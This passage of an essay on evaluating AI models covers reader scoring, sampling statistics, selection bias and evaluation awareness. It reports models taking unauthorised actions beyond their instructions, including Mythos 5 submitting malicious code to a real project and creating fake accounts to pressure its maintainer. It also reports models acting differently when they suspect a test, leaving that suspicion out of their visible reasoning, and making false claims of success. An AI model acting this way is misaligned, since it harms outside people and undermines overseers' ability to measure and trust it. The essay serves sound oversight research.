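Clear prose can also hide mistakes. When engineers asked the model to explain why a system had failed, it usually named a single root cause and overlooked other contributing factors. It also frequently mistook correlation for causation. An explanation that attributes a failure to one faulty setting may read well, and only someone who knows the system is likely to ask what else went wrong. As models improve, knowing the subject should therefore become more useful and noticing clumsy phrases less useful.

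These observations come from staff and early testers, and Anthropic did not measure how long people took to find each kind of mistake, but they fit what Kahneman and Klein would predict. A reader who goes through 100 transcripts will see about ten examples of a fault that appears in 10% of them, but only about one if a better model cuts the rate to 1%. If that fault also takes weeks to come to light, she gets less practice and slower feedback. In outside tests, Mythos Preview made false claims of success significantly less often than Claude Opus 4.6, which is good for users but gives readers fewer examples to learn from.

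More time and better checks can partly make up for this. An engineer who can't see a bug by reading may find it by running the program, and a doctor can look up a dose. The same model was also good at finding subtle bugs in code review, so a model reader could help if it doesn't share the faults of the model whose outputs it reads.

### Giving readers a score

A team could test its readers by having someone who is not a reader plant faults in some ordinary transcripts. A fault might be an invented source or a false claim to have run a test. The readers wouldn't know which transcripts contain a planted fault, how many do, or what kinds of fault to expect.

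Suppose two readers each go through 100 transcripts, of which 20 contain a planted fault.

| | Planted faults found | False alarms among the other 80 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 15 (75%) | 15 (19%) | 1.56 |
| Reader B | 11 (55%) | 1 (1%) | 2.37 |

Reader A finds more of the faults, but partly because she objects to more of everything. Psychologists separate skill from eagerness with a measure called d′ ("d prime"):

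d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of faults found, F is the share of sound transcripts flagged as faulty, and z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A reader who flags transcripts at random scores 0, however many she flags. B is the better reader by this measure, but a company mainly worried about missing faults might still prefer A and have someone else check the transcripts she flags.

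The objections to transcripts without planted faults need to be checked again, because some may be about real faults. Twenty planted faults are also too few to give a precise score, so Reader A's true detection rate could plausibly be between about 53% and 89%.

Russell and colleagues ran a scored test along these lines, with known answers, sound texts mixed in, and confidence ratings. It scored readers on whether they could tell who had written an article. A test for evaluators would have to score them on how well they find faults, preferably scoring each kind separately. The test should also include people with no special experience, because a high score could mean that the planted faults were easy to see.

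Somebody has to think of a fault before planting it, so the test can't fully measure how well readers notice faults nobody has thought of. It would help to have an outsider choose the faults and to keep the list from the readers, so that they don't know what to look for. Showing them the list afterwards would also give them prompt feedback, which their work seldom provides.

Readers would need retesting whenever the model changes. Reader 3 recognised 87%, 100% and 93% of the models' articles in the first three rounds, but then missed five out of six articles by the next model. A company that had stopped testing after the third round would have hired Reader 3 as an expert.

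## What a sample of outputs can show about a model

A reader who judges every transcript correctly can still be wrong about the model, because she sees only a tiny share of its outputs. Her sample may be too small or unrepresentative, and the model may behave differently when it detects signs that it is being tested.

### How many outputs it takes

If a behaviour appears in a share p of a model's outputs, the chance that a given output doesn't contain it is 1 − p. The chance that none of n outputs contains it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a reader's chance of seeing it at least once is

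1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a model invents a quotation once in every 1,000 replies. Someone who reads 200 replies has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) of seeing an invented quotation. If the model writes a million replies a day, about 1,000 of them will contain one. To have a 95% chance of seeing one, the reader would have to read about 3,000 replies.

| How often the behaviour appears | 20 outputs | 200 outputs | 3,000 outputs |
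|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 88% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 18% | 87% | over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 18% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 2% | 26% |

The same formula helps a reader who has found nothing. She can rule out any rate so high that she would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no cases. The limit is the rate at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, the left side is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so the limit is roughly

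p = 3 / n

If a behaviour appears in none of n outputs, its rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The limit is about 1.5% for 200 outputs and 0.1% for 3,000. The rule is slightly too cautious for small samples. For 20 outputs it gives 15%, while the exact limit is 14%. The rule gives only an upper limit, and the true rate may be zero.

Some behaviour is too rare to find by reading a sample. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. The search found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. If each incident had filled one transcript, someone reading 200 transcripts at random would have had about a 0.4% chance of finding at least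 one, and someone reading 3,000 about a 6% chance. Anthropic used an AI agent for the search, but when a behaviour is this rare, most of the transcripts an agent flags may be false alarms.

### Which outputs she read

The formula assumes that the outputs are independent and representative. They are independent if finding the behaviour in one output doesn't make it more likely in the next. They are representative if she drew them at random from the outputs she wants to describe.

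Readers often break the first assumption by sending the same prompt several times. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 always makes the model invent a quotation, and the other 999 never do. A reader who sends 20 prompts ten times each has 200 outputs, but her chance of seeing an invented quotation is 2%, the same as if she had sent each prompt once. Repeating a prompt only shows how much the model's replies to that prompt vary.

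Hand-picked prompts break the second assumption. Suppose a model invents quotations in 1% of its answers about obscure books and in no others, and 10% of users' questions are about such books. The overall rate is then 1 in 1,000. Someone who asks 200 questions about cooking will never see the fault, however carefully she reads. If she asks 200 questions about obscure books instead, she has an 87% chance of seeing it at least once. But if she finds two cases and reports 1% as the rate for ordinary use, her figure will be ten times too high.

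The collection a reader samples from may also be incomplete. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have had internet access, and one of them contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A rate of four in 481 million would be misleading, though, because most of those transcripts probably came from runs that gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. All four incidents came from tests by one outside partner, in which Claude had been told that it had no internet access.

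The starting situation can greatly change how often a model behaves a certain way. In July 2026, UK AISI gave several models a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with real internet access. Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real, unrelated software project by submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attack caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

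UK AISI's *Incident Report* records unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the figure for Mythos 5 at nine of 43 runs, or 21%, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 35%. Anthropic also restarted Mythos 5 from one point in the transcript, and it began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

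UK AISI later ran Mythos 5 through 100 simulated scenarios, which Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The 21%, 83% and 60% figures measure different actions in different starting situations, so they don't conflict. In the simulated scenarios, for example, the model began with a summary of its earlier failed attempts, which may have made an attack more likely. None of the three figures measures how often Mythos 5 attacks people in ordinary use.

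### Why a failure proves less than a success

In July 2020, soon after OpenAI gave a limited group of users access to its model GPT-3, the pseudonymous writer Gwern reminded them that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". In the same post, reproduced in *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), Gwern reported fixing most of their own failures with GPT-3 by improving the prompt or changing the settings.

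A sample of outputs can show that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. A model can write a sonnet if some prompt gets it to write one, so a single good sonnet is enough to show this. To show that it can't, a reader would have to try every prompt, which is impossible.

This problem occurred with GPT-3. Gwern reports that it did far better at arithmetic when people put commas in the numbers. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 at first scored below chance, but better prompts raised its score to over 70%.

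Settings can also hide an ability. At a temperature of zero, a model that gets a question wrong will usually repeat the same wrong answer. One reply to the forum post *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* points out that the same model might be right almost every time if the user drew several random answers and kept the one that ranked highest. A hundred identical wrong answers at temperature zero therefore amount to only one observation, and are much weaker evidence than they appear.

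Similarly, UK AISI found in 2026 that raising the limit on how much computing power current agents may use changes their measured capability. An agent that fails under a low limit may succeed under a higher one.

Gwern's rule needs some qualification, though, because one correct answer is good evidence of an ability only if the model was unlikely to reach it by guessing or recall. A model that guesses at yes-or-no questions will be right half the time. Another reply to the forum post suggests that GPT-3 might have stored the answers to short sums without being able to do arithmetic.

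Failures also count for something. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a model can or can't do a task, and believes that if it can, her 20 varied prompts had a 90% chance of revealing it. If all 20 fail, the probability that the model can do the task falls from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%

The 90% is the weak point, because she seldom knows how good her search was. But without an estimate of that, an enthusiast could answer every failure by saying that a better prompt must exist, and no evidence could show that a model lacks an ability.

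The asymmetry also applies to bad behaviour, so transcripts that contain no lies don't prove that a model can't lie about its work. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

### Striking outputs and the ones nobody shares

People usually see a new model's output because someone thought it worth sharing. Gwern measured models by how many samples he had to read to find one worth showing. With the largest version of GPT-2, he read 50 to 100 poems for each one he selected. With GPT-3 and a good prompt, he read about five, perhaps only three. Selected poems from the two models might look equally good, so readers need to know how many were rejected to see how much better GPT-3 was.

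*Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* describes how people select a model's outputs in several stages. A user can ask for another reply if she dislikes the first, or trim the end of a good one. She then shares the interesting transcripts and forgets the boring ones, and other people pass on the most interesting of the transcripts she shared.

Suppose one reply in 20 is striking, and 1,000 users each try a prompt up to ten times, stopping at the first striking reply. About 400 of them will get one. If users post only those, the public will see none of the roughly 7,600 ordinary replies, and people will reasonably but wrongly conclude that striking replies are typical of the model.

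Critics also select which outputs to show. For their critique of GPT-3, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis first tried their questions on AI Dungeon, a game built on a version of the model. They left out the questions that the game answered reasonably and kept no record of them. They disclosed this, and their examples still prove that GPT-3 could make those mistakes, but not how often it did. In another experiment, Davis listed every example he had run with his prompt, so a reader can at least count the failures. GPT-3 sometimes dismissed meaningful questions as nonsense, and it answered "I don't know" to many easy ones.

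One commenter on the forum post sensibly noted each time a reply had been regenerated, drew more samples around any result that seemed impressive, and included some failures. The commenter also doubted that a number is enough, since being told that only 30% of the answers were correct is not the same as reading the foolish ones that made up the other 70%.

### One person's way of asking

A reader who shares all her transcripts may still get an unusual view of a model, because she writes all the prompts. UK AISI found in 2026 that a user's phrasing affects how sycophantic the reply is. A reader who tends to write "I think this plan is strong, don't you?" may therefore see much more flattery than a colleague who writes "What are this plan's weaknesses?" The two can disagree about what the model is like even if both describe their transcripts accurately.

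Reading more of her own conversations won't fix this. If she finds no flattery in 3,000 of them, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the rate of flattery, but only for prompts written the way she writes them. She would do better to swap 20 prompts with a colleague whose style is very different, or to rewrite her own prompts in several styles and compare the replies.

Habits of this kind are hard to notice in oneself. Someone who is always brisk with a model may think the model itself is brisk. Long conversations probably make this worse, because each reply depends on everything she has already written.

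### When the model suspects a test

Even a varied set of prompts may not be representative if the model recognises that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reports a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers that it suspected a test and would prefer them to be honest about what was happening.

Suppose a model flatters users in 10% of ordinary conversations but in only 1% of those it takes for tests, and it recognises 80% of test conversations. The rate in testing will be

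0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

The true rate in ordinary use is more than three times the rate in the test conversations, so reading more of them will only make the evaluator more confident in a wrong estimate.

OpenAI studies a broader category that it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. One reason for the broader term is that models don't distinguish neatly between kinds of scrutiny. In an example from OpenAI, a model working on a task about falsified logs speculated in detail about how the scoring worked, and referred to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment". Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) say in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests.

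The problem seems to be growing. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, as TheZvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In real use, models seldom write about being evaluated. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of its own staff's coding conversations and in about 0.03% of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. Both figures are probably too low, because people checked only what an automatic monitor had flagged.

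UK AISI faced this problem when it investigated the attack on the software project. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two suspicions a model may have, because they distort the results in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack because it believes nobody will get hurt, so the test may overestimate how often it would attack real people. If the model instead thinks somebody is testing its alignment (whether it acts as intended and stays within its limits), it may behave well for that reason, and the test may underestimate the danger.

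In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated. It tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs. It is hard to know what it would do if it believed the target was real, but these attacks went beyond its instructions even in a simulation.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. The newer models also showed much more awareness that this was an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about the explanation.

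Making a test more realistic helps, but it is difficult. When UK AISI placed an agent in a sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment), the agent identified the institute by name and reconstructed part of its research activity, despite the staff's precautions.

Another approach is to replay real conversations with a new model. According to the blogger ngloverr, OpenAI published a method in June 2026 that does this with 1.3 million conversations, with identifying details removed, and a model it has not yet released. The models apparently could hardly distinguish the replays from real use. If a behaviour never appeared in 1.3 million independent replies, its rate would be below about 1 in 430,000. But no person could read that many replies, so this limit depends on how reliably a scanner detects the behaviour. The method is also less informative about how a long conversation would develop,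 because the recorded user can't react to the new model's reply.

### What the visible reasoning leaves out

The reasoning that a model writes before it answers may not reveal whether it is aware of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues had the full reasoning of every model they studied. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when they asked it afterwards what the evaluation was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time.

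This doesn't prove that Mythos 5 had been hiding a suspicion, because the question may have prompted an idea that played no part in the run. But we also can't take the 2% as a measure of how often the model was aware of the test, because models don't write down everything that affects their answers.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers asked models questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, it had presumably used the hint, but its reasoning often didn't mention it. A person reading that reasoning would have found a plausible route to the answer, with no sign that the model had got it from the hint.

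In 2026 Anthropic looked for evaluation awareness in activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, and found signs of awareness that the model had not put into words. Readers who have only the text can't repeat this check, and researchers can misinterpret activations. But the finding means that a transcript with no mention of a test is weak evidence that the model didn't suspect one.

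A model's visible reasoning can also mislead. Mythos 5 often wrote that the project's maintainer was simulated, and gave poor reasons. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers have such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning". A reader who didn't check the reasoning against the evidence might have thought the model had made an honest mistake.

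Asking the model about an attack was no more reliable. The researchers edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 used to continue its task, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run they observed, even after 16 additions. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

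An evaluator learns more by changing what a model knows and watching what it does, as these researchers did, than by asking it. To check for evaluation awareness, an evaluator could run the same task with and without obvious signs of a test, such as a file path containing the word "benchmark". A difference in behaviour would show that the signs affect the model, whatever it writes about them. Finding no difference would be less informative, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

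### From one output to a random sample

One output shows only that this version of the model did something once, with this prompt. The museum transcript isn't enough to conclude that the chatbot tends to make false claims or that it is less honest than a competitor.

Twenty outputs support a little more, depending on where they came from. If she sent the museum question 20 times and saw the false claim in 15 replies, the model clearly makes it often when asked that question. If she drew 20 real conversations at random and found the claim in six, she can say it is common, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 52%. If she found it in none, it might still appear in as many as 14% of conversations.

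Twenty outputs per model are usually too few to compare models. Suppose a reader finds false claims in six of one model's replies and two of another's. If the two models were equally likely to make false claims, and eight of the forty replies contained them, the split would be at least this uneven almost a quarter of the time. The reader can reasonably say that the first model looks worse and is worth testing on a larger sample.

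A random sample of real use is the only one of these that supports a claim about how often users meet a behaviour. If she finds false claims in 12 of 3,000 conversations, she can report a rate of 0.4%, with a plausible range of about 0.2% to 0.7%. She should also give the model version, the product and the dates, and say which conversations the company left out, such as those from users who had opted out of data collection. Sampling conversations at random can give a different rate from sampling users at random, because a few heavy users may account for many of the conversations.

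If a sample of 3,000 conversations contains no false claims, the true rate could still be almost 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a service that handles 10 million conversations a day would produce nearly 10,000 false claims. A company might accept this if the claims were about a museum. If the behaviour were an attack on a real person's software, the company would need a much larger sample, and safeguards that work even if the model attacks.
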